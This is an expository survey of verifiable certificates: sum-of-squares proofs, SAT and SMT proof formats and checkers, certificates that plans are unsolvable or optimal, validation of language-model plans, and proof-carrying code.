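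### Sums of squares

With polynomials in place of linear expressions, proving that p never falls below m means proving that p − m is never negative. One certificate is a way of writing the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example:

x⁴ − 4x + 3 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x − 1)²

The checker expands the right side and compares coefficients. Every nonnegative polynomial in one variable has such a certificate, but some nonnegative polynomials in more variables don't. For example, Theodore Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, yet it isn't a sum of squares.

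To find the squares, software looks for a Gram matrix, a symmetric matrix Q with p = vᵀQv, where v lists powers of the variables. For x⁴ − 4x + 3 and v = (1, x, x²), the possible matrices have rows (3, −2, −a), (−2, 2a, 0) and (−a, 0, 1) for some number a. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z. For positive a, completing the squares gives:

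x⁴ − 4x + 3 = (x² − a)² + 2a(x − 1/a)² + (3 − a² − 2/a)

The last bracket is 0 at a = 1 and negative at every other positive a. If a numerical solver returns a = 0.99, the remainder is about −0.0003, so the result does not prove the original claim. This difficulty arises because the polynomial touches zero at x = 1. For x⁴ − 4x + 4, which stays above zero, any a between about 0.54 and 1.67 works.

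*Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes a standard repair by Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo. The method rounds the entries of the solver's matrix to fractions, then replaces the result with the nearest matrix that reproduces the polynomial exactly. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the numerical matrix and δ is its distance from the matrices that fit the polynomial, a rounding error below √(λ² − δ²) guarantees a valid certificate. The method requires λ to be positive, so it fails for x⁴ − 4x + 3, whose only valid Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 0. In such cases the software has to guess the exact values, as with 1/3 above, and check them. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) combines both methods to prove polynomial inequalities in Lean.

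A user who can accept a slightly weaker bound can keep the error and account for it. With a = 0.99, the identity above still proves that x⁴ − 4x + 3 is at least −0.00031. *Spectral gap for the cohomological Laplacian of SL₃(ℤ)* (2022) uses this approach for a result in algebra and bounds the error rigorously with interval arithmetic.

Rounding a numerical solution to a rational one is worth the effort when the exact constant matters. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) refutes a conjecture of Etienne de Klerk and Monique Laurent with a rational certificate for x₁x₂⋯x₈ + 11/1000. The certificate began as a high-precision numerical solution, but the final checks that the matrices are positive semidefinite and that every coefficient matches use only exact fractions.

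## Proofs from SAT and SMT solvers

Like the integer solvers above, SAT solvers split a problem into cases, but their variables can only be true or false. The input is a list of clauses, each of which joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The user can check a satisfying assignment by reading through the list once. An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a refutation, because even a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, too many to try one by one.

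No assignment satisfies all four of these clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

Resolution is one way to prove this. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, at least one of the other literals in the two clauses must be true. So clauses 1 and 2 give a, clauses 3 and 4 give "not a", and these two results give the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals that could be true, so deriving it proves the formula is unsatisfiable.

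A resolution proof lists, for every new clause, the two earlier clauses it was derived from. The rules in SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) ended support for these proofs. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) explains that they were too complicated to produce and took too much space, and that no recent entrant had wanted to use them. Solvers now usually write down only the new clauses, and the checker uses unit propagation to work out why each one follows. In unit propagation, when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true, and setting it may force literals in other clauses. To test a new clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP), the checker assumes that all its literals are false and propagates. If this makes every literal of some clause false, the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

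The RUP proof for the example has two lines, a and the empty clause. To test a, the checker sets a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false, so a follows and becomes clause 5. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, so the checker propagates immediately. Clause 5 makes a true, and clause 3 then forces c to be true, which makes both literals of clause 4 false.

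Most modern solvers can produce such proofs with little extra work. A solver guesses values for variables and propagates the consequences. Each time it reaches a contradiction, it learns a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Every clause learned this way passes the RUP test, so the solver only has to write it to a file.

### DRAT and LRAT

The DRAT format extends RUP by letting the solver mark clauses it no longer needs for deletion, so that the checker has fewer to search. It also adds a rule that allows clauses the formula doesn't imply. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable x as an abbreviation for "a and b" by adding the clauses (x or not a or not b), (not x or a) and (not x or b). The formula doesn't mention x, so it can't imply these clauses, but they are harmless because any satisfying assignment can be extended by giving x the value of "a and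 b".

The RAT rule works on a clause C and one of its literals, l. The checker resolves C with every clause D that contains the negation of l, and tests each result by RUP. If they all pass, the proof may add C. This is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but makes C false can be changed to satisfy both by making l true. Only the clauses D could become false after this change. But each resolved clause was true before it, when all the literals in C were false, so each D has another true literal. Adding C may therefore remove some solutions but never all of them, so a refutation still proves that the original formula is unsatisfiable.

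Altmanninger (2020), in *Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken*, found that a large fraction of the solver proofs from one SAT competition broke the DRAT standard because they included deletions of single-literal clauses that the checker was meant to ignore.

A DRAT checker also has to search for the clauses that propagate, and doing this quickly on huge files requires a complicated program. The LRAT format adds hints so that the checker doesn't have to search. In the example, the line for clause 5 carries the hint "1, 2" and the line for the empty clause carries "5, 3, 4". The checker visits the clauses in that order and confirms that each one forces a literal, except the last, which must be false. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) traces this idea to an earlier format, GRIT, and notes that LRAT's designers also produced a checker verified in the theorem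 prover ACL2. Another verified checker, cake_lpr, has a correctness proof that covers its machine code.

The hints can come from the solver or from a separate program that reads a DRAT proof. Nobody needs to trust that program, since a wrong hint can only lead to a rejection. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) takes this approach with automatically generated SAT solvers. gratgen converts their DRAT proofs, but even if it prints "verified", the result counts as a success only if the verified checker gratchk accepts the converted proof.

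Unverified checkers have contained errors. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, used AI agents to write verified checkers and compared them with existing tools. One existing tool, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints, so it "verified" a refutation of a satisfiable formula. Another, drat-trim, read the literal −010 as −8 because a leading zero marks a base-8 number in some programming languages. It therefore treated x₈ and ¬x₁₀ as contradictory.

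Philipp's own checker had a fault in a part that its proof did not cover. A version with two exit calls deliberately swapped still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The correctness proof now covers the choice of verdict, but the short functions that print it are still trusted.

### Proofs in the SAT competitions

The organizers of the early SAT competitions could not confirm an "unsatisfiable" answer. According to SAT Competition's *Checking results and outputs*, in 2002 they counted a solver as buggy only if it answered "unsatisfiable" for a formula that was already known to be satisfiable or that another entrant had satisfied. The 2011 competition had a special track for certified answers, but solvers in the main track didn't have to produce proofs. The organizers made proofs compulsory in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013 and for every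 entrant in the main track in 2020. Under the 2026 rules, set out in SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single incorrect proof disqualifies a solver.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers had 5,000 seconds for each formula and the checking tools had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. Checking usually took about as long as solving, but LRAT checking was much faster. Memory was a bigger problem, and several runs crashed at around 20 gigabytes, partly because of big proofs. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest competition proofs are approaching a terabyte.

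A verified checker can now be as fast as an unverified one. On 64 proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, Philipp's checker matched the speed of the unverified lrat-trim when using one processor thread, and took about 38% of lrat-trim's time when using eight. On smaller proofs it was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but it relies on an unverified compiler, which cake_lpr does not. These timings are rough because the laptop used to measure them was also doing other work.

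Parallel solvers are harder to certify because their threads exchange learned clauses, so one thread's proof depends on the others. The "Safe" configuration of the solver Mallob checks each step during the search. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, explain that Safe has to use CaDiCaL as its underlying solver because it needs proofs with hints. The "Quick" configuration, built purely for speed, runs mostly on another solver, Kissat. Quick won the 2026 Parallel track, where proofs are optional. Mallob's developers report in *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) that Safe did significantly worse. The same group has since designed a format, PalRUP, that lets many processors write and check a proof in parallel.

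### Cutting planes and symmetry

Clauses are a clumsy way to express counting arguments, and some formulas have no short resolution refutation. VeriPB, a proof format with a checker of the same name, uses linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. The clause "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1. A cutting-planes proof can add inequalities, multiply or divide them by positive whole numbers, and round up after dividing. For example, adding a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1 gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives a + b + c ≥ 2.

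The same rules can justify the steps of constraint solvers, which work with higher-level conditions such as "these cells all hold different numbers". Suppose that three cells must differ and that the first two can hold only 1 or 2. Then the third can hold neither. To prove this, let xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ be 1 if the first, second or third cell holds the number i:

- The first two cells each hold 1 or 2, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.
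- No number appears twice, so x₁ + y₁ + z₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ + y₂ + z₂ ≤ 1.

Adding the second pair and subtracting the first leaves z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) combines derivations of this kind with RUP steps that justify the solver's backtracking. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) uses cutting planes for arguments about whether the number of true variables is odd or even. DRAT proofs of these arguments had been too resource-intensive to be practical.

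Symmetry breaking was harder to certify. If swapping p and q leaves a formula unchanged, every solution with p true and q false has a counterpart with p false and q true. The solver can therefore add the clause "not p or q" and avoid searching both cases. DRAT can justify this for one symmetry, but the new clause may destroy the formula's other symmetries. According to *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows whether DRAT can justify breaking those as well.

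VeriPB solves this with a dominance rule, which treats each assignment as a binary number, with p before q. The proof may add a constraint if every solution that violates it has a mirror image that still satisfies the original formula and is a smaller number. The mirror image may violate constraints added earlier, because the smallest solution of the original formula must still satisfy every added constraint. If it violated one, its mirror image would be a smaller solution.

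To compare two assignments to n variables, the original method used one inequality with coefficients 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Writing these out takes on the order of n² bits. Anders and colleagues instead used extra variables to compare the assignments digit by digit. They tested both methods on 982 competition formulas with symmetries:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs written | 930 | 982 |
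| Checked by VeriPB | 806 | 893 |
| Checked by CakePB, which is formally verified | 732 | 799 |

These proofs cover only the added symmetry constraints, not the search that follows. Satsuma, the symmetry-breaking program in the experiment, was also part of the solver that won the 2026 Main track, where proofs are required.

Checking proofs is still too slow for some uses. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) adds VeriPB proofs to a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Writing the proofs slowed the solver by a median of 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. The developers considered proof checking with the version of VeriPB available then too slow for practical use.

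### What an SMT proof has to cover

In an SMT formula, statements such as x ≥ 3 take the place of true/false variables. Consider these three constraints:

- x ≥ 3 or x ≥ 5
- x + y ≤ 4
- y ≥ 2

The SAT solver inside an SMT solver is given only "p or q", r and s, which it can easily satisfy. A separate arithmetic procedure finds that x ≥ 3, x + y ≤ 4 and y ≥ 2 cannot all hold, and adds the clause "not p or not r or not s", called a theory lemma. A second lemma rules out x ≥ 5 in the same way, and unit propagation then gives a contradiction. The certificate must also justify each lemma. Farkas multipliers, which certify that a linear system has no solution, are enough here. With all multipliers equal to 1, the three inequalities in the first lemma add up to 5 ≤ 4.

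DRAT's extra rule is no longer safe in SMT, where a variable can stand for a statement such as x ≥ 5. Suppose x ≥ 5 is the only constraint. No clause contains x ≥ 3, so the rule would allow a proof to add "not (x ≥ 3)". The repair argument depends on changing the truth value of one literal without affecting the others, but x cannot be both at least 5 and less than 3. Philipp's SMT format omits the rule for this reason.

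SMT solvers also simplify the input before they search, by rewriting expressions, replacing statements about all x with particular instances, and introducing new names. If the proof doesn't cover these steps, it may refute a formula that the user never wrote. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new SMT solver that produces proofs. Input files can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignored the command to withdraw it. It reported a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption, and a verified LRAT checker accepted the proof, which was a valid refutation of a different problem from the one in the file.

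### Proof formats and their gaps

SMT solvers have no common proof format. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) lists LFSC and Alethe among the formats the solver cvc5 can write, and adds that some proof steps lack support. In LFSC, developers define the proof rules in a separate file, along with small programs that test when a rule applies, so one general checker can handle many sets of rules. Alethe began with another solver, veriT, and allows fairly coarse steps. The checker Carcara can break these into finer ones.

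cvc5's own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), follows the solver's internal reasoning closely and has more than 662 rules. Some only combine earlier results, such as the rule that a = b and b = c give a = c. Others require the checker to compute something, such as the normal form of a polynomial, or to look up a rewrite in a table. These rules are easy to get wrong. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in an unverified checker for a subset of CPC inside Linux, including unsound rewrites.

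In *Lean-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) measured the share of cvc5's output that checkers can confirm, using 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 SMT competition. They compared their tool, Lean-SMT, with Ethos, an unverified C++ checker, and with SMTCoq, which is verified in Rocq and reads proofs from old versions of veriT.

| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Accepted | Accepted with no holes |
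|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

A hole is a proof step that the solver includes without justification. Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs, but only 84% were accepted and had no holes. The user has to trust cvc5 for the unjustified steps. SAT proofs can have similar gaps. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes DRAT proofs with "trusted additions", which are clauses that a separate part of the search supplies and the checker accepts without testing.

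Philipp's format for the SMT solver z3 treats holes more strictly. A hole always fails its check, and the checker rejects the whole proof if the final contradiction depends on it. His tools certified all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus needed to verify them. But he had designed the format around this code, so the result doesn't show how well the format would handle other programs.

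### Replaying proofs in Isabelle and Lean

A proof assistant can use an SMT solver without trusting it by rebuilding the solver's proof and checking it with the assistant's own kernel. Isabelle's Sledgehammer works this way. It selects facts that may be useful, sends them to external provers with the goal, and can replay a proof from veriT step by step.

Lean-SMT does the same for Lean and cvc5. It supports only about 200 of the CPC rules, which is one reason it accepted fewer proofs than Ethos. For most of these rules Mohamed and colleagues proved a matching Lean theorem, and for the rest they wrote small programs that construct or compute the proof. If a step has no translation, Lean-SMT shows it to the user to prove by hand.

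Translating a Lean goal for an SMT solver can introduce errors. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one element, while Lean allows empty types, so "every element has property P" implies "some element has property P" for the solver but not in Lean. Lean-SMT translates the problem anyway, and replaying the solver's proof in Lean fails if a step needs an element that Lean cannot show to exist.

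Mohamed and colleagues also tested Lean-SMT on 5,000 problems generated by Sledgehammer. It rebuilt 2,847 proofs with no holes, compared with 2,180 for Sledgehammer with veriT, mainly because cvc5 solved more of the problems. Replay took less than a second for 98% of the proofs. SMTCoq is faster on the problems it can handle because it runs a verified checker instead of rebuilding every step, but someone has to prove that checker correct again whenever the proof format changes.

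### Comparing answers from several solvers

A user could instead run several solvers and see whether they agree, which needs no proof format and works with any solver. Philipp found real bugs by testing solvers against cvc5, exhaustive enumeration and his own checkers. The solver z3 answered "unsatisfiable" when asked for a set B that contains 0, has elements only from {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has a union with itself of size 4. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. Another solver, clasp, reported one of its solutions as optimal, but found a better one when Philipp changed a setting.

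But agreement is weak evidence when solvers are derived from the same code. Philipp found that two related solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, misread the same construct in the input language, so both reported "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. At least 12 of the 26 sequential solvers in the 2025 SAT competition had "Kissat" in their names, so they probably share much of their code. On the hardest problems, there may also be no second answer to compare. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), from the organizers of a competition for solvers of 0/1 inequalities, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer checked only against other solvers "is not reliable".

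For SAT, comparing two solvers' answers often isn't faster than checking a proof either. A second solver has to repeat the whole search, while checking an LRAT proof from CaDiCaL takes less time than finding it. The case for comparison is stronger for SMT, where many proofs have holes or use rules that the checkers don't support. SMT-COMP (2026), the annual SMT competition, has a track for validating satisfying assignments but none for proofs. Comparison can also catch some errors that proof checking misses. A second solver that read the input correctly would have given a different answer from Sundance, even though Sundance's proof passed the LRAT checker.

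## Checking plans and proving that no plan exists

Planning software looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a goal. As with SAT solvers, a solution serves as its own certificate, but a claim that no solution exists needs a separate proof.

A planning task consists of facts that can be true or false, a start, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Planners usually read tasks in a standard language called PDDL. Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the goal is to have the package in London. A checker can replay the plan "load, drive, unload" like this:

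| Action | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| load | truck in Paris, package in Paris | truck in Paris, package in truck |
| drive | truck in Paris | truck in London, package in truck |
| unload | truck in London, package in truck | truck in London, package in London |

The checker accepts the plan because every precondition holds when its action starts and the goal holds at the end. If the plan began with "drive", the checker would reject it at "load", because the truck would no longer be in Paris.

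The best-known checker of this kind is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report that they first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. A shared checker also settles what PDDL means, since developers who have proved their planner sound may have done so only for their own reading of the language. VAL can also suggest repairs for a faulty plan.

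Replaying a plan takes time proportional to its length, but some tasks with short descriptions have only very long plans. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, which a computer can replay easily. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one. For 60 discs, a checker that replayed a billion moves per second would need more than 36 years.

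Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) point out in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and "complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into this one. If every unsolvable planning task had a short certificate that was quick to check, so would every true claim in PSPACE, and few computer scientists believe that. So although the methods below work well on many tasks, we can't expect them to work on all of them.

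### Certificates that no plan exists

In 2016 a planning competition devoted to unsolvable tasks had no way to check the answer "no plan exists". To discourage guessing, the organizers disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks if it wrongly called one of them unsolvable. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed a certificate that consists of a set of states with three properties:

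- The set contains the start.
- It contains no goal state.
- Every action that is possible in one of its states leads to a state that is also in the set.

Any plan would have to leave such a set to reach the goal, but no action leaves it. For example, suppose a button flips two switches together, both switches start off, and the goal is to have the first on and the second off. The certificate is the set containing off/off and on/on. It includes the start and excludes the goal, and pressing the button only moves the system from one member to the other. "The switches agree" is therefore an inductive invariant, like evenness in the example of the counter.

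The scheme is sound, and it is complete because whenever a task is unsolvable, the set of all states reachable from the start meets the three conditions. But that set may be too large to write down. With a hundred pairs of switches, each with its own button, there are 2¹⁰⁰ reachable states. A formula can describe them briefly, using two clauses per pair to state that its switches agree. If the goal requires one pair to disagree, the two clauses for that pair are enough. They also allow unreachable states in which other pairs disagree, but the proof is still valid as long as the three conditions hold.

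### Keeping the check cheap

A compact formula doesn't guarantee a quick check. To test the third condition, the checker asks, for each action, whether some state satisfies the formula before the action and violates it afterwards. With arbitrary formulas, this question can be as hard as any problem given to a SAT solver. Eriksson and colleagues therefore restricted the formulas to types for which the check takes polynomial time:

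- In a 2-CNF formula, each clause has at most two literals.
- In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one literal that isn't negated.
- A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order and shares identical parts.

For the two switches, let a mean that the first switch is on and b that the second is on. The 2-CNF formula has the clauses "not a or b" and "a or not b". To test whether the button preserves the first clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false after a press, so a is true and b is false. Before the press, a must have been false and b true, which violates the second clause. The check for the second clause is similar.

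None of the three types suits every planner. Many planners use heuristics, which quickly estimate the distance to the goal, and discard a state if the heuristic shows that the goal is out of reach. One heuristic, h², works out which pairs of facts can never be true together. These pairs are easy to write in 2-CNF, but the equivalent BDD may be enormous. Another, merge-and-shrink, searches a simplified version of the task, and its results are easy to write as a BDD. The 2017 certificates could cover either heuristic but not a planner that used both.

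The 2018 proof system removes this limit by building the argument in steps. A state is dead if no plan passes through it. Suppose that every action from a set of states S leads either back into S or to a state already proved dead, and that S contains no goal states. Then every state in S is dead. A proof that the initial state is dead shows that the task is unsolvable. Different steps of the proof can use different types of formula.

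Eriksson and colleagues compared both kinds of certificate on 697 unsolvable tasks. Planners had 30 minutes for each task and the checker had four hours. The first heuristic in the table, hmax, ignores that actions can make facts false.

| Search method | Certificate | Solved without certificates | Certificate produced | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 2017 | 211 | 135 | 125 |
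| hmax | 2018 | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| merge-and-shrink | 2017 | 230 | 200 | 163 |
| merge-and-shrink | 2018 | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| merge-and-shrink with h² | 2018 | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| clause learning | 2018 | 385 | 386 | 383 |

With hmax, the overhead still reduced the number of tasks the planner solved by a fifth, but with clause learning it made almost no difference. The newer certificates were often much smaller for merge-and-shrink. In the most extreme case, the certificate shrank from 19.2 gigabytes to 60 kilobytes.

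At first the checker rejected some certificates from the clause-learning planner because the planner's code differed from the paper that described it. The code used extra information about mutually exclusive facts, which the certificates left out because they followed the paper. The planner's answers weren't wrong, but nobody had noticed that the published argument didn't justify them.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) argues that certificates don't help people understand why a task is impossible, and looks instead for intermediate points that every plan would have to pass through. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) deals with tasks whose actions take time. It translates the task into a network of automata and proves that every plan corresponds to a run of the network, so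 if no run reaches the goal, the task has no plan.

### Certificates that a plan is the cheapest

VAL can confirm that a plan works and add up its cost, but it can't confirm that every other plan costs at least as much. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) describes two ways to prove this. The first is to prove that a modified version of the task is unsolvable. To show that no plan costs less than 10, for example, it adds a cost counter to the task and forbids any action that would bring the total to 10 or more.

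The counter can make an easy problem very hard. Suppose there are n lights, each with its own switch, and the goal is to turn them all on. A good planner finds the best plan after examining n states. With the counter added, the same planner must examine 2ⁿ − 1 − n states, which is over a million for 20 lights. The program that adds the counter also becomes part of the trusted computing base, since no certificate covers its work.

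The second method proves lower bounds on the remaining cost directly. If the only actions in a state cost 6 and 4, and the states they lead to are at least 2 and 5 away from the goal, respectively, then the first state is at least 8 away, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. Mugdan and colleagues verified every certificate in their experiments, though with noticeable overhead. But Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) object in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that the method is tied to planners that search forward from the start. It is unclear how the method could efficiently cover heuristics computed backward from the goal.

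Dold and colleagues instead use an invariant about pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. To prove that every plan costs at least B, the certificate shows that:

- the invariant holds at the start with cost 0
- every action preserves it
- it doesn't hold for any goal state with a cost below B

For the lights, a suitable invariant is "the number of presses so far is at least the number of lights that are on". Both numbers start at 0, and each press turns on at most one light, so the invariant always holds. Turning on all 20 lights therefore takes at least 20 presses, and proving this doesn't require enumerating the roughly one million states.

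Such inequalities suit the VeriPB proof format, so Dold and colleagues write their proofs in a subset of its rules. They show how to generate these proofs from A*, a standard search algorithm that examines states in order of cost so far plus estimated remaining cost. The invariant covers the states A* has examined, and the heuristic provides an argument for the states it left out. By their analysis, logging the proof slows the search by at most a constant factor for two families of heuristics, but they don't report measured times.

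*Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, a formalization in Isabelle, proves that this certificate format is sound and that a completed A* run yields a valid certificate. Language models wrote much of it. Its author guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in proving the soundness theorem, while Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little interaction. The proof covers the mathematics of the format but not the program that checks the certificates.

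### Plans from language models

A language model can't guarantee that its plans are correct, but it doesn't need to if a validator checks them. Early models mostly failed to produce correct plans. In 2022 Subbarao Kambhampati's research group published a paper on its planning benchmark, titled *Large language models still can't plan*, and later released a larger benchmark, PlanBench. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using models only to generate candidate plans. External checkers test each plan and return any errors so the model can try again, and the user receives only plans that pass.

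Newer models need less help. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 new tasks from eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. The tasks were much harder than PlanBench's. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, they had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. The models couldn't use tools. The conventional planners they were compared with had 30 minutes per task. Obfuscated versions of the tasks replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

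| Producer | Valid plans, normal names | Valid plans, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. The random names didn't fully disguise the tasks, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the domains from their structure. But even on the four it never recognized, it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with normal names.

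The totals don't show the large differences between domains. On Rovers, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and the conventional planner LAMA solved 34. The models also used far more computing power than the conventional planners, which ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A valid plan from a model may not be optimal, and a model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. Proving that a plan is optimal or that no plan exists still requires the certificates described above.

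Models can also write the PDDL and leave the search to a conventional planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests this approach on four PlanBench datasets. The approach raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%, but made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash, which averaged about 97% either way. If the model leaves out a precondition, the planner can find a plan that VAL accepts for the wrong task, a risk that doesn't arise when the model plans directly from a given PDDL file. A person therefore has to check the PDDL, because it is now the specification.

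### Plans that are valid only in the model

Even a carefully written task describes the world imperfectly. VAL can confirm that the truck's plan follows the rules in the file, but not that the road to London is open. Howey and colleagues note that some goals, such as political or secret ones, can't be expressed in any planning language. In those cases VAL can still check whether a human planner's actions can be executed, but people have to judge whether the result is what they wanted.

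A more detailed model can catch more faults, but it is harder to check. Howey and colleagues extended VAL to quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a spacecraft's battery, which must never fall below a minimum. VAL must check such conditions throughout an action, not only at its beginning and end. One of their examples requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above 0 while t goes from 0 to 3. The value is 1 at the beginning and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore has to find where such expressions cross zero, which is difficult in general, so it restricts the equations a task may contain. In *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, Howey, Long and Fox also consider events the planner does not choose.

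Proofs that no plan exists are especially sensitive to actions missing from the model. A plan can still work if the model omits some actions, since the plan doesn't use them. An unsolvability certificate has to cover every action, so a single omission can make it worthless in practice. For example, a proof might rely on two switches always agreeing. This holds if one button is the only way to move them, but not if someone can open the switch box and flip one by hand.

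## Proof-carrying code

A checker can replay a plan because the plan starts from one known state. A program's inputs aren't known in advance, so a check must cover every state in which the program might start. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) considers the small programs from untrusted sources that sometimes have to run inside an operating-system kernel, which controls a computer's memory and devices. For example, a network monitor may give the kernel a filter that picks out the packets the monitor needs. The filter runs fastest as ordinary machine code inside the kernel, but there a single bad write to memory can crash the whole computer.

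Earlier kernels either interpreted packet filters and checked each memory access at run time, which was slow, or accepted only code from a trusted compiler. Necula and Lee required the code's producer to send a formal proof that the code is safe. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the code, and then runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

### The safety policy

The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts:

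- The verification-condition generator is a program that reads machine code and computes a formula. If the formula is true, the code never makes a forbidden memory access.
- The axioms determine what counts as a proof of the formula. They cover ordinary logic and the processor's 64-bit arithmetic.
- The precondition states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code, such as which register holds which address.

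A policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the code returns. For example, it might require the code to have released a lock.

The producer runs the generator, proves the formula it produces, and sends the proof with the code. The kernel then runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the proof proves the resulting formula. It can't take the formula from the producer, because a dishonest producer could send one that is true but irrelevant to the code.

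The generator's rules come from an idealized DEC Alpha processor that stops before any forbidden access. Necula and Lee proved by hand that code with a valid proof never triggers this stop. The real processor lacks this safeguard, but it behaves identically on code that never triggers it.

### A worked example

Suppose the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. An entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may always read its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel calls the process's code with the tag's address in register r0, so the data word is at r0 + 8. If mem[a] stands for the contents of address a, the main conditions in the precondition are:

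- r0 is readable
- r0 + 8 is readable
- if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable

Here is a simplified version of Necula and Lee's program for this table:

1. Load the tag at r0 into r1.
2. If r1 = 0, go to line 4.
3. Store r2 at r0 + 8.
4. Return.

The generator works backwards from the last line. For each line, it computes what must be true just before that line for the rest of the program to be safe.

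| Line | Condition before the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | true | this policy has no postcondition |
| 3 | r0 + 8 is writable | line 3 writes there |
| 2 | if r1 ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable | the program skips line 3 when r1 = 0 |
| 1 | r0 is readable, and if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable | line 1 reads r0 and puts mem[r0] into r1 |

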